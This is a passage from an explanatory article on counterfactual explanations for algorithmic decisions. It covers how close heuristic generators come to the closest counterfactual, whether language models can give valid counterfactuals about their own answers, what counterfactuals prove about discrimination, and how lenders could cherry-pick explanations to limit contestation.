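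| Dataset | Features | Feature Tweaking | LIRE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 graded from 1 to 10 | 1.6 (93.2%) | 2.3 (0%) | 2.8 (2.2%) |
| Diabetes | 8 numerical | 3.2 (79.3%) | 2.4 (0%) | 4.4 (1.0%) |
| Seeds | 7 numerical | 1.9 (78.5%) | 3.4 (0%) | 4.8 (1.0%) |
| COMPAS | 6 categorical or yes-or-no | 1.0 (41.4%) | 1.1 (0%) | 1.0 (15.1%) |
| FICO credit | 10 categorical or yes-or-no | 1.0 (63.0%) | 1.3 (0%) | 1.3 (16.6%) |

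The gaps are small on the two datasets without numerical features, probably because a heuristic can't change a yes-or-no feature by more than necessary, as it can with a number. If the closest counterfactual makes someone a homeowner, another counterfactual can be farther away only by adding other changes or choosing different ones. The earlier COMPAS result fits this explanation, since Parmentier and Vidal treated two of the dataset's features as numbers and found a ratio of 4.5.

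The ratios for Feature Tweaking make it look better than it is, because they leave out the cases where it fails. On the breast cancer data, its ratio improved from 2.4 to 1.6 as the forest grew from 5 trees to 100, while its failure rate rose from 69% to 93%. Presumably the cases it could still solve were increasingly the easy ones. LIRE never fails, so its averages cover every case. On the Seeds data, its ratio rose from 2.5 to 3.4 over the same range of forest sizes.

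DiCE took longer than the exact method on all five datasets, even when the exact method's time included preparing its map. For 1,000 breast cancer cases, DiCE needed about 33 minutes and the exact method about 10. LIRE was faster than both. In their solver comparison, Khouna and colleagues cite these two tree-ensemble studies for the claim that heuristics regularly return counterfactuals more than ten times as far away as the closest one. Only three of the averages in those studies exceed ten, all for Feature Tweaking in the 2021 study. The highest average in the 2026 benchmark is 5.8, for DiCE on a forest of five trees.

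Small gaps also occur outside tabular data. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (2026) looks for the fewest films to remove from a user's history so that a recommender system no longer puts the same film first. An exhaustive search found sets averaging 7 films, only slightly smaller than those from the heuristics. However, this test included only users for whom a heuristic had found a set of fewer than 20 films, which may have excluded the heuristics' worst results.

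### Gaps that come from pursuing another goal

A ratio counts all extra distance as failure, even when the generator gives up closeness by design. The look-up of real people, LIRE and DiCE are all designed for goals besides closeness, such as realism or variety. Feature Tweaking is designed to find a nearby counterfactual, so its extra distance comes mostly from search errors.

Heuristics can return counterfactuals much farther away than the closest ones because they look for realistic cases. Parmentier and Vidal computed the closest counterfactuals with and without a rule that excluded unusual cases, using an outlier detector that classed 10% of the training data as unusual. With the rule, the average distance rose from 0.03 to 0.56 on Credit, an almost 19-fold increase, and from 0.09 to 1.13 on the German credit dataset. It stayed the same on the news and spam datasets. A generator that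 always returned the closest realistic counterfactual would therefore have a ratio of about 19 on Credit relative to the unrestricted optimum.

None of the unrestricted counterfactuals for Credit passed the realism test in 2021, but 70% passed a similar test in the later solver comparison by Khouna and colleagues. The extra distance needed to make a counterfactual realistic may therefore depend heavily on the details of the test and the forest.

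A fairer comparison holds both methods to the same rule. Suppose the example lender accepts only counterfactuals within a distance of 1 of a real record. This excludes "income 41", which is 1.45 from the nearest record. One of the two records belongs to a refused applicant, and no valid counterfactual lies within 1 of it. The other belongs to the approved borrower with income 40, debt 6 and 3 years in the job. That borrower is 2.5 from the applicant, so any point within 1 of the borrower is at least 1.5 from the applicant. "Income 40, debt 8" is exactly 1.5 away, which makes it the closest counterfactual the rule allows. "Income 38, debt 7" also satisfies the rule and is 1.55 away, so its gap falls from 41% to 3%.

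### Different runs and different generators

A generator that relies on chance can return "income 42, debt 9" on one run and "income 38, debt 7" on the next, and both are valid. Averages over many people and several random seeds hide this variation, but the applicant receives only one of the results. Parmentier and Vidal present the closest counterfactual as the remedy because its mathematical definition fully specifies it, regardless of the search method.

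That is true of the distance but not always of the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Maps* gives full results for four tissue samples from the breast cancer data. It measures distance as the total number of points by which the nine measurements change. For the first sample, two exact methods both prove a distance of 8 but return different counterfactuals. One raises the score for normal nucleoli by 2 points, while the other leaves that score unchanged and raises the score for uniformity of cell shape by 2 points more than the first does. The remaining changes are the same.

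A heuristic can return a counterfactual that is only slightly farther away than the closest one but changes different features. For the second sample, which the forest classed as benign, the closest counterfactual changes only the score for bare nuclei, from 4 to 5. Feature Tweaking changes only the score for adhesion, from 4 to 6, so its counterfactual is one point farther from the sample. Both changes lead the forest to class the sample as malignant.

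*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows the same problem in an Australian credit dataset, where ten counterfactual algorithms gave widely varying answers for one applicant. Brughmans, Melis and Martens studied the problem in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), subtitled "how transparency can be misleading" and cited in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), disagreement is particularly wide between methods that optimise different measures of quality. An organisation could exploit this disagreement by choosing the answer that suits it. But disagreement isn't an error in itself, since Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals.

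### Asking a language model for its own counterfactuals

When a language model makes a decision, a user can ask it what would have changed the answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether the counterfactuals that models give are valid and how close they are. They asked seven models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had between two and four features and fewer than 2,000 possible cases. They had each model decide every case, so they knew which counterfactual was closest.

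They then asked for counterfactuals, first without mentioning the size of the change and then with an instruction to make the smallest change that would work. They tested each reply in a new conversation. Excess distance here is how much farther a valid reply is from the original input than the closest counterfactual is, measured in Gower distance, where 1 is the full span of the data.

| | Any counterfactual | Smallest counterfactual |
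|---|---|---|
| Valid on the income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Exactly the closest, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| OpenAI's o3: valid | 100% | About 40% |
| OpenAI's o3: excess distance on the three tasks | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

For comparison, "income 38, debt 7" has an excess Gower distance of 0.015. Without the instruction, o3's counterfactuals had at least ten times that excess distance. When asked how a house would have to differ to cost more than $1.5 million, o3 described one with the dataset's maximum floor area and maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors 46% of the time. With the instruction, its valid replies were about as close as "income 38, debt 7", but most of its replies did not change the decision. No model found the closest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task.

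Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials, so difficulty with the distance function can't explain its results. Unstable decisions were not the main problem either, as 91.4% of one model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. In 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning, they found no attempt to predict the model's own decision on the changed case. Telling the model to do so step by step raised the share of valid counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%.

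The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Software can also put each candidate to the model as a fresh question, as the researchers did to find the true minimum, instead of relying on the model to predict its own decisions.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. They found that leaving the earlier answer and the request for a counterfactual in the conversation when the model was questioned again could considerably change how many counterfactuals appeared valid. On school mathematics problems, it made many more appear valid. Without that context, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time on these problems. In one case, they asked a Llama model to alter a problem so that its answer would become 25. The correct answer to the altered problem was 22, and the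 model answered 26.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed the model's decision rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits were mostly small, but nobody knows the smallest possible edit to a film review, so the study does not show how close the models came to it. Asking a model to identify the reasons for its decision before editing led to smaller edits that changed the decision less often. The instruction in Mayne and colleagues' study had a similar effect.

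### Undoing changes and sliding back

Black-box access to the model is enough to reduce many of these gaps. The first step is to undo each change in turn, run the model again, and leave the change undone if the new decision holds. The second is to move each value that is still changed back towards the person's own, stopping just before the decision flips back. Martens and Provost's final step, which restores words to a document if their removal wasn't needed, is a version of the first.

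Suppose a generator tells the refused applicant "income 38, debt 7, years 3".

| Step | Counterfactual | Score | Distance | Farther than the closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Income 38, debt 7, years 3 | 30 | 2.05 | 86% |
| Undo the extra year | Income 38, debt 7 | 28 | 1.55 | 41% |
| Slide income back | Income 35, debt 7 | 25 | 1.25 | 14% |

Completely undoing either the income change or the debt change would lose the approval, so the procedure keeps both. It can then lower income to 35, where the score is exactly 25 and the debt can't move back at all. Moving the debt back first would instead give "income 38, debt 8.5", at a distance of 1.175, which is 7% farther than the closest counterfactual. Neither order reaches the closest, "income 41", because income would have to rise while the debt returned to 10, and the procedure only moves values back. Starting from "income 42, debt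 9", the same two steps do find the closest counterfactual, by undoing the debt change and then lowering income to 41.

The breast cancer samples in *Counterfactual Maps* show both outcomes on a real forest. For the first sample, LIRE returns a counterfactual at a distance of 10. It makes the same changes as one of the two closest counterfactuals, plus an unnecessary change to the score for mitoses. Undoing that change reduces the distance to 8. For the third sample, LIRE's counterfactual is at a distance of 13 and the closest is at 4. The closest lowers the score for uniformity of cell shape, which LIRE's does not change, so undoing or sliding LIRE's changes cannot produce it.

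The repair can also undo changes that serve another purpose. LIRE may have made the extra change to the mitoses score to keep its counterfactual similar to real cases, and reversing it could make the counterfactual less realistic. Someone who wants a realistic counterfactual would have to check both the decision and the realism after each step.

Undoing changes one at a time does not always make a counterfactual irreducible. Suppose the example lender also refuses anyone whose home and bank branch are in different cities. The applicant lives and banks in York, and the software returns "income 41, home in Leeds, branch in Leeds". Moving only the home or only the branch back to York creates a mismatch, so the lender refuses. It also refuses if the applicant undoes only the income change. All three changes therefore look necessary, but moving both the home and the branch back to York leaves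 only the change to income 41, which the lender approves.

If every change in the counterfactual can only help the applicant, whatever the other features are, undoing a second change never repairs the harm from undoing the first, so it is enough to test undoing each change on its own. The original example lender works this way for a higher income, a lower debt and more years in the job. For other models, one has to try undoing every group of changes. With k changes there are 2ᵏ − 2 groups, so the number of queries rises from 6 for three changes to 1,022 for ten.

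## What does a counterfactual prove about a decision?

Suppose the refused applicant receives a letter saying, "If your income had been £38,000 and your debt £7,000, we would have approved you." The applicant could draw several conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| What the applicant may conclude | True of the example lender? | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| With income 38 and debt 7, the model would have approved me | Yes | One query |
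| Neither change would have been enough without the other | Yes | Two further queries |
| No smaller change would have been enough | No | An exact method to prove it, or one query to refute it |
| With that debt, any income above 38 would also have been enough | Yes | A proof covering every such income |

The first conclusion is only that the model approves one particular point, so distance doesn't matter. The third is about every point nearer than 1.55, and trying an income of 41 refutes it.

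The fourth conclusion also covers many points, but they don't have to be near the applicant. It holds here because more income always raises the score. It could fail with another model, and knowing the closest counterfactual would not rule that out, because it is on the edge of the approval region and gives no information about the points beyond.

Only the third conclusion is about closeness. However, people may also draw a conclusion about discrimination from a counterfactual, and closeness matters there too, though less obviously.

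### If the counterfactual changes someone's race

The law restricts the use of protected attributes, such as race or sex, in decisions. Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactuals as evidence that such an attribute affected a decision. They state that, for the distance functions they consider, if a counterfactual changes someone's race, that person's treatment depends on race. They do not prove this, but there is a short proof for closest counterfactuals.

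Let x be the person's data and x′ a closest counterfactual, which changes race and perhaps other features. Let x″ be x′ with race changed back to its actual value.

1. Every changed feature adds to the distance, so x″ is nearer to x than x′ is.
2. No valid counterfactual is nearer than x′, so x″ is not valid, and the model refuses it.
3. The model approves x′ and refuses x″, and these two differ only in race. Race therefore decides the outcome for someone with those other features.

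The proof still works if several counterfactuals tie for closest, because x″ is strictly nearer than all of them.

The first step holds for the Manhattan and Euclidean distances that Wachter and colleagues used, but it can fail when distance is measured as the largest change to any single feature. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, offers this distance as well as the sum of the changes. For the example lender, the closest counterfactual under the largest-change distance moves every feature by 0.5, to income 35, debt 8 and 3 years in the job, which scores exactly 25. If the lender also records which of two groups an applicant belongs to, the model ignores this entry, and changing it counts as 0.2, then a counterfactual that makes the same changes and also switches the group still has a largest change of 0.5. It therefore ties for closest, even though switching the group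 does not affect the score.

### Undoing the race change

The proof also fails for a counterfactual that is merely close. To see how, add a group flag to the loan model, with 0 for the applicant's own group and 1 for the other group:

score = income − 2 × debt + 2 × years in the job + w × flag.

The applicant's score is still 14, and the lender still approves at 25. If w is 0, the model ignores the flag, but a heuristic generator could return "income 42, other group", which is valid with a score of 26. Anyone who applied Wachter and colleagues' rule to it would wrongly conclude that the model treats the groups differently. The second step of the proof does not hold for this counterfactual because there are nearer valid ones, such as x″ (income 42, the applicant's own group).

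One more query makes the inference valid. The applicant, or the lender before sending the letter, undoes only the group change and runs the model again. If the result is a refusal, the third step follows, whatever the distance function and however far away the counterfactual is. For a closest counterfactual, the answer follows from the proof, so the query is unnecessary.

| Weight w | Counterfactual | Score | Score with the group change undone | Score with only the group changed |
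|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Income 42, other group | 26 | 26 | 14 |
| 3 | Income 39, other group | 26 | 23 | 17 |
| 3 | Income 42, other group | 29 | 26 | 17 |
| 12 | Other group | 26 | 14 | 26 |

In the second row, undoing the group change reverses the approval, so the model depends on group. The third row uses the same model, but the group change is unnecessary because an income of 42 is enough for approval in either group. If the approval remains after the group change is undone, the counterfactual isn't evidence that the model depends on group, but the model may still depend on it.

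The proof also works for a counterfactual that is not the closest, provided it has been proved close enough. Suppose w is 3 and changing the group counts as 0.2. "Income 39, other group" is at a distance of 1.1, while the closest counterfactual, "income 38, other group", is at 1.0. Undoing the group change in the first reduces its distance to 0.9, which is less than 1.0, so the model must refuse the result. In general, when distance is a sum of changes, an idle change can't count for more than the counterfactual's excess over the closest distance. An exact solver that stops early can provide a bound on this excess, but a heuristic generator cannot.

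As with the home and the bank branch in York, undoing only one of two linked changes can mislead. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose recorded title and sex do not match. If a man is given the counterfactual "income 41, title Ms, sex female" and undoes only the change of sex, the model refuses him, so the lender appears to favour women. He has to undo both changes together.

### How often changes are idle

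*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* suggests how often the extra query would matter. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva took valid counterfactuals from three generators. For each one, they computed a set of feature values that guarantees the new decision whatever the other features are. If this set leaves out a changed feature, the person could undo that change and keep the new decision. The table gives the share of counterfactuals with at least one such change.

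| Generator | Boosted trees | Small neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres, which samples points in widening shells around the person | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| DiCE | 22.6% | 9.2% |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 99.2% | 82.6% |

These figures are minimums, because each counterfactual can have several such sets and a different one might reveal more idle changes. The last row also depends on how the researchers ran the method. The software package they used started each search from a record with the desired decision, and they asked for a predicted probability of 1, far beyond the decision boundary. The resulting counterfactuals changed about 20 features on average. Wachter and colleagues' examples changed only one or two, so we shouldn't apply the 99% to them. Still, someone who uses the package this way and assumes the decision depends on every changed feature will nearly always be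 wrong about at least one.

Wachter and colleagues' inference about the two Black law students has better support, because they searched separately for each value of race and kept the closer result. If changing race had been unnecessary, the search with race unchanged should have found the same exam score at a smaller distance. It did not, though it could have stopped at a local minimum and missed that point. Running the model on each student's new exam score and actual race would have shown whether the race change was necessary, but the published tables do not report this check.

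### Would the other group have been approved?

When w is 3, "income 39, other group" proves that the model depends on group. But changing only the group flag gives 17 points, and the lender still refuses, so the lender would not have approved the applicant just for belonging to the other group.

Group membership changes the income the applicant needs. With a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job, someone in the applicant's group needs an income of 41 and someone in the other group needs 38. Group therefore decides the outcome only for people who earn at least 38 but less than 41. The applicant earns 30 and would be refused in either group, so the extra £3,000 of income the lender requires from the applicant's group did not cause this refusal.

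Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only protected features would reverse it, and a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) biased if it makes at least one biased decision. By these definitions, the applicant has received an unbiased decision from a biased classifier if the weight is 3, and a biased decision if it is 12. Wachter and colleagues' phrase about the treatment of the individual could refer to either kind of bias. A closest counterfactual that changes race along with other features proves only that the classifier is biased.

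An example from Darwiche and Hirth shows that even a favourable, unbiased decision can reveal a biased classifier. A college's model admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are the protected features. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result guarantee it. However, her grades and hometown would also have guaranteed it, and neither would have done so alone. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if a minimal set of facts that guarantees a decision includes a protected feature, the classifier makes a biased decision about somebody. In this example, it makes one about Nancy, who has good grades but did not pass the exam, is not male and does not come from a rich hometown. The model rejects her but admits Heather, who differs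 from her only in hometown.

A decision is biased only if every minimal sufficient set includes a protected feature. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes an applicant, Scott, whose admission has four minimal sufficient sets, each with a protected feature. Scott would lose his place if he did not come from a rich hometown.

One can test whether a particular decision is biased by entering the person's data again with only the protected attribute changed. This does not require a counterfactual generator. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes this comparison with two applicants, Alice and Bob, who differ only in gender. If the model rejects Alice and accepts Bob, its decision about Alice is biased.

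With several protected attributes, one must also test combinations. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant who would have got an interview as a white man, but not if only their race or only their gender had been different. Each additional yes-or-no attribute roughly doubles the number of queries.

### If the counterfactual leaves race unchanged

Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. In their law-school experiment, the same model produced counterfactuals that changed race for Black students but not for white students.

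This is true even of closest counterfactuals. With a weight of 3, the applicant has two main candidates. "Income 41" is at a distance of 1.1, and "Income 38, other group" is at 0.8 plus the distance assigned to changing the group.

| Distance for changing the group | "Income 38, other group" | "Income 41" | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Includes the group change |
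| 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | Leaves the group unchanged |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows. A number that a programmer chose determines whether the closest counterfactual reveals the dependence, and the result changes at 0.3.

The omission can be much more serious. Suppose changing the group counts as a distance of 1.2 and the weight is 100. An otherwise identical applicant from the other group scores 114, and the lender approves them easily. The refusal is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, yet the closest counterfactual is still "income 41", because 1.1 is less than 1.2. An exact method would prove that this is the closest, and its result would omit group. A generator that returned several close counterfactuals might include "other group", from which the applicant would learn more about how the lender treated them.

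Proving that group never matters is harder than finding a case where it does, because it requires showing that no two possible applicants who differ only in group would receive different decisions. For a weighted sum, it is enough to check that the weight on group is zero. For a more complicated model, someone with white-box access could use an exact solver to check whether such a pair exists. Like proving that no smaller change would have been enough, this means proving that something does not exist, but it does not involve a distance function.

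### Dependence and unlawful discrimination

A decision can depend on a protected attribute without being unlawful. Freiesleben and colleagues compare two similar loan applicants, aged 17 and 18. A lender can justifiably approve only the older one, because they differ in legal capacity. The counterfactual "If you had been 18, we would have approved you" is valid and changes only age. It proves that the decision depended on age, but not that the lender did anything wrong. Wachter and colleagues note in a footnote that showing the influence of a protected attribute does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since there may be factors that justify using it.

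Conversely, a model can disadvantage a group without using the protected attribute as an input. In a segregated city, a postcode can serve as a proxy for race, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues say that deleting protected attributes from the data is often not enough. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) distinguishes a protected attribute's direct effect on a decision from its indirect effect through other features. Changing only the protected attribute in a query tests for the direct effect.

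*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) instead examines how a person's other features would have differed if they had belonged to another group. Suppose the loan model gives the flag no weight, but employers pay the other group more, and the applicant would have earned 42 as a member of that group. Changing only the flag leaves the score at 14, which correctly shows that the model does not use the group entry. Changing the income as well raises the score to 26, and the lender approves, which shows that the applicant's group may still have led to the rejection. Calculating the second score requires a causal account of how group affects income, which the model cannot provide.

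A counterfactual for one person also doesn't show how much a model harms a group. Huang and Grote point out that a biased decision about one member doesn't directly imply discrimination against the whole group, and Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias. With a weight of 3, the lender refuses members of the applicant's group who score at least 22 but less than 25, and would approve them if they belonged to the other group. If 40 of the group's 1,000 applicants score in that range, the lender refuses 40 people because of the weight. If none do, it refuses nobody because of the weight, but "income 39, other group" is a valid counterfactual for the refused applicant either way.

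## Does contesting a decision need the closest counterfactual?

Freiesleben and colleagues claim in a footnote that maximal closeness is "less essential" for contesting a decision than for recourse. They give no argument for this there, but their main results support it, as does a separate argument by Huang and Grote. The main difficulty with the claim is that a lender free to send any close counterfactual can choose one that gives the applicant nothing to contest.

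### When similar people get different decisions

Someone who contests a decision needs an idea of what the correct decision would have been. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches whether the loan applicant would repay. Since the lender cannot observe that, they also call a decision epistemically correct if it matches what the applicant's features warrant. If 80% of people with the applicant's features repay, and the lender accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 70%, approval is epistemically correct even if this applicant later defaults.

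A counterfactual can reveal an error with the help of what they call the continuity rule, which is that people with very similar features should receive the same decision. Suppose the rule applies to a refused applicant and to a counterfactual version of that applicant, whom the model approves. One of the two decisions must then be epistemically incorrect:

1. Because the rule applies, the correct decision is the same for both.
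2. The model refuses the applicant and approves the counterfactual version.
3. If the refusal is correct, the model should also have refused the counterfactual version, so the approval is wrong. If the refusal is incorrect, the model made its error in the applicant's own case.

Their first theorem adds a distance, ε (epsilon). If a counterfactual is within ε of the applicant, the model makes an error somewhere within ε of the applicant. The counterfactual need not be the closest one. The distance shows only roughly where the error is, and the three steps above do not use it.

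Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this using a model with one feature, ranging from 0 to 1. A person's chance of repaying equals the feature's value, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. The model fits badly and approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. Let ε be 0.1.

| Applicant | Model's decision | Counterfactual | Model's decision | Which decision is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
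| 0.20 | Refused | 0.26 | Approved | The approval |
| 0.80 | Refused | 0.74 | Approved | The refusal |

The first row is nearly their own example, and the second follows from the same model. Both counterfactuals are 0.06 away. The first applicant has no grounds to contest the refusal, because the model should have refused at 0.26 as well. The second should have received the loan. Someone who knows only the two decisions cannot tell which applicant's situation they are in, and a closer counterfactual would not help. The first applicant has no closest counterfactual, since the model approves only above 0.25, but the theorem still applies.

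It is harder to show that the continuity rule applies. Every lender with a threshold treats some nearly identical people differently. The example lender refuses the applicant at an income of £40,000 and approves at £41,000. If incomes £1,000 apart always had to lead to the same decision, £30,000 would have to be treated like £31,000, £31,000 like £32,000, and so on, until the lender had to approve everyone or refuse everyone. The applicant therefore needs a reason why this particular difference should not matter.

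Freiesleben and colleagues found a case in a German credit dataset where the applicant would have reason to object. A decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone a better risk. The case is extreme, partly because they chose the refused applicant with the nearest counterfactual. The tree was also right in only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. Even here, the conflict doesn't show whether the tree should have approved at 1,344 or refused at 1,382. The exact size of the change matters little, since an approval at 1,400 would raise the same objection.

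Distance matters more if similarity is the applicant's only argument. Suppose the example lender agrees to review a refusal whenever the model would approve someone within a distance of 1.2. The refused applicant, with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job, qualifies because "income 41" is at 1.1. If the lender's software returns only "income 38, debt 7", at 1.55, the applicant appears not to qualify. Raising the debt in that counterfactual to 8.5 shortens the distance to 1.175, which is within the limit. The applicant can qualify with any counterfactual within the limit, even if it isn't the closest. If the software returns one outside the limit, there may still be another within it, and in general only an exact method can prove that there isn't.

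### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Most models make errors somewhere, so an error in a similar case is weak grounds for reversing a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match whether the applicant would repay | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
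| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the applicant's features warrant | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | A counterfactual that conflicts with the continuity rule |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model misestimates the risk in some similar case | A feature that moves the estimate in an implausible direction |

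They prove that a counterfactual combined with the continuity rule establishes the third level, and give an example where it does not establish the second. LIME and Anchors, two other popular explanation methods, do not establish a higher level either. For the top two levels, they recommend evidence that does not require searching for the closest counterfactual.

Equally good models can disagree because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times, and 70 of the models refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it used, that model can be treated as a random draw from the 100, with at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to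 report this kind of disagreement, using models selected without looking at the applicant's features. This minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 50%. It can show that the decision depended partly on luck, but not that the refusal is more likely wrong than right.

Wrong data give the applicant a stronger case. If the model decides correctly when its inputs are correct, and the applicant's true features lead to approval, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The lender could deny this only by questioning its own model. The relevant counterfactual is the applicant's true record, however far it is from the one on file. Suppose the lender has confused the applicant with someone of the same name, and the applicant actually has an income of 55, a debt of 12 and 8 years in the job. That record is 6.0 away from the one on file, more than five times as far as "income 41",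 but its score of 47 leads to approval, which shows that the refusal was incorrect.

A closest counterfactual can even leave out the value that is wrong. Suppose the only mistake is in the recorded debt, which should be 4. The correct score is 30 − 8 + 4 = 26, so the lender should have approved the application. The closest counterfactual, "income 41", gives the applicant no reason to check the debt figure. But an applicant who owes only £4,000 and is given "income 38, debt 7" will see that something is wrong.

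In a similar case described by Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt compared with her income. If the bank told her which ratio would have been low enough, she could work out that hers is already below it and notice the error. But any entry in her record could be wrong, and the counterfactual she receives may not concern the wrong one. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply show her the record and ask her to confirm it. This weakens Wachter and colleagues' argument that a counterfactual spares people from looking through all their data, at least when a decision uses only a few dozen entries.

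The strongest evidence is often information that was not in the model's input. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts, handwritten notes or a version history, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, making the best use of extra information leads to no more wrong decisions than predicting without it. A lender rarely has a model that can estimate how much the contract improves the chance of repayment, so the two sides have to negotiate. No counterfactual from the existing model, closest or otherwise, can include the contract, because the model has no feature for it.

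### Evidence that can start a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contesting a decision. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count demanding a review or a rerun as a form of such a demand. They adopt a triggering standard, under which the evidence need only show a serious possibility of error, rather than an overturn standard, under which it must be enough to reverse the decision. Evidence of a nearby error could meet the triggering standard even if the error would not justify reversing a refusal, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such an error may be a starting point for a challenge.

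Huang and Grote argue that, under the triggering standard, a person may rely on any valid counterfactual, minimal or not. Their example is Kenji, whom a company's model rejects for a job. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. If he could cite only the smallest change, he would have no grounds for complaint. They see no reason for this restriction, because similarity depends on context and is hard to measure. They consider a counterfactual relevant if it varies a feature that the decision-maker should not use and the decision depends on that feature robustly enough to justify a review.

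To contest a decision, a person sometimes needs facts about themselves as well as a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a real applicant with bipolar disorder who did badly on personality tests for low-skill service jobs. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have been offered an interview if he had scored better. To build a case on it, he also has to show that his illness lowered his score but did not affect his work. Reports from his earlier jobs support the claim about his work. Another candidate might receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports, so a distance function cannot determine which counterfactual will be useful to whom.

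In their example of a model that fails to generalise, a hospital's model puts Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable for most people. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can argue that the pattern does not apply to him, and that he is probably among the 5% of people whom a 95% accurate model gets wrong. This is a good reason to review the prediction but not to reverse it, because thalassaemia can itself cause fatigue, so the prediction may still be right. He also needs to know a fair amount of medicine to make the argument.

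Checking every counterfactual that might reveal discrimination requires testing combinations of changes, because changing two attributes together can reverse a decision that neither change would reverse alone. The number of tests grows quickly. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three attributes, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Attributes with more values require even more tests. For example, two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups give 60 combinations, 59 of which differ from the applicant's own.

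### Who chooses the counterfactual?

If any valid counterfactual is acceptable, the lender can choose the one that suits it. Kenji's employer would presumably tell him about the extra year of experience. Huang and Grote take this worry from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who call the practice "explanation hacking". *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that the trend towards explanations designed for recourse invites this practice, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Huang and Grote reply that understanding is not enough for contestation. Even if Kenji's race was not the main reason for his rejection, he can still object that it made the difference.

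A decision-maker has a lot of freedom in choosing which explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* reports that switching between explanation algorithms could bring any feature into the explanation for one refused credit applicant. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a provider whose interests conflict with the applicant's has enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest. The provider can choose the explanation algorithm, its settings and sometimes the reference data, and it controls the exact shape of the decision boundary.

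Requiring the closest counterfactual would remove some of this freedom. If the model gives the other group 3 extra points and an official distance function counts a change of group as 0.2, the lender has to send "income 38, other group", at distance 1.0, rather than "income 41", at distance 1.1. The requirement helps the applicant here by taking the choice away from the lender, even though being closer doesn't itself make a counterfactual better evidence.

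The protection fails if the lender also picks the distance function. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives an example with a woman of 30 who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. A lender refuses her and finds five valid counterfactuals, including these two:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Euclidean distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
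| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first counterfactual makes the fewest changes, and the second is the closest by Euclidean distance. Both measures are standard. A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can look at the candidates, say it uses Euclidean distance, and truthfully report the second as the closest.

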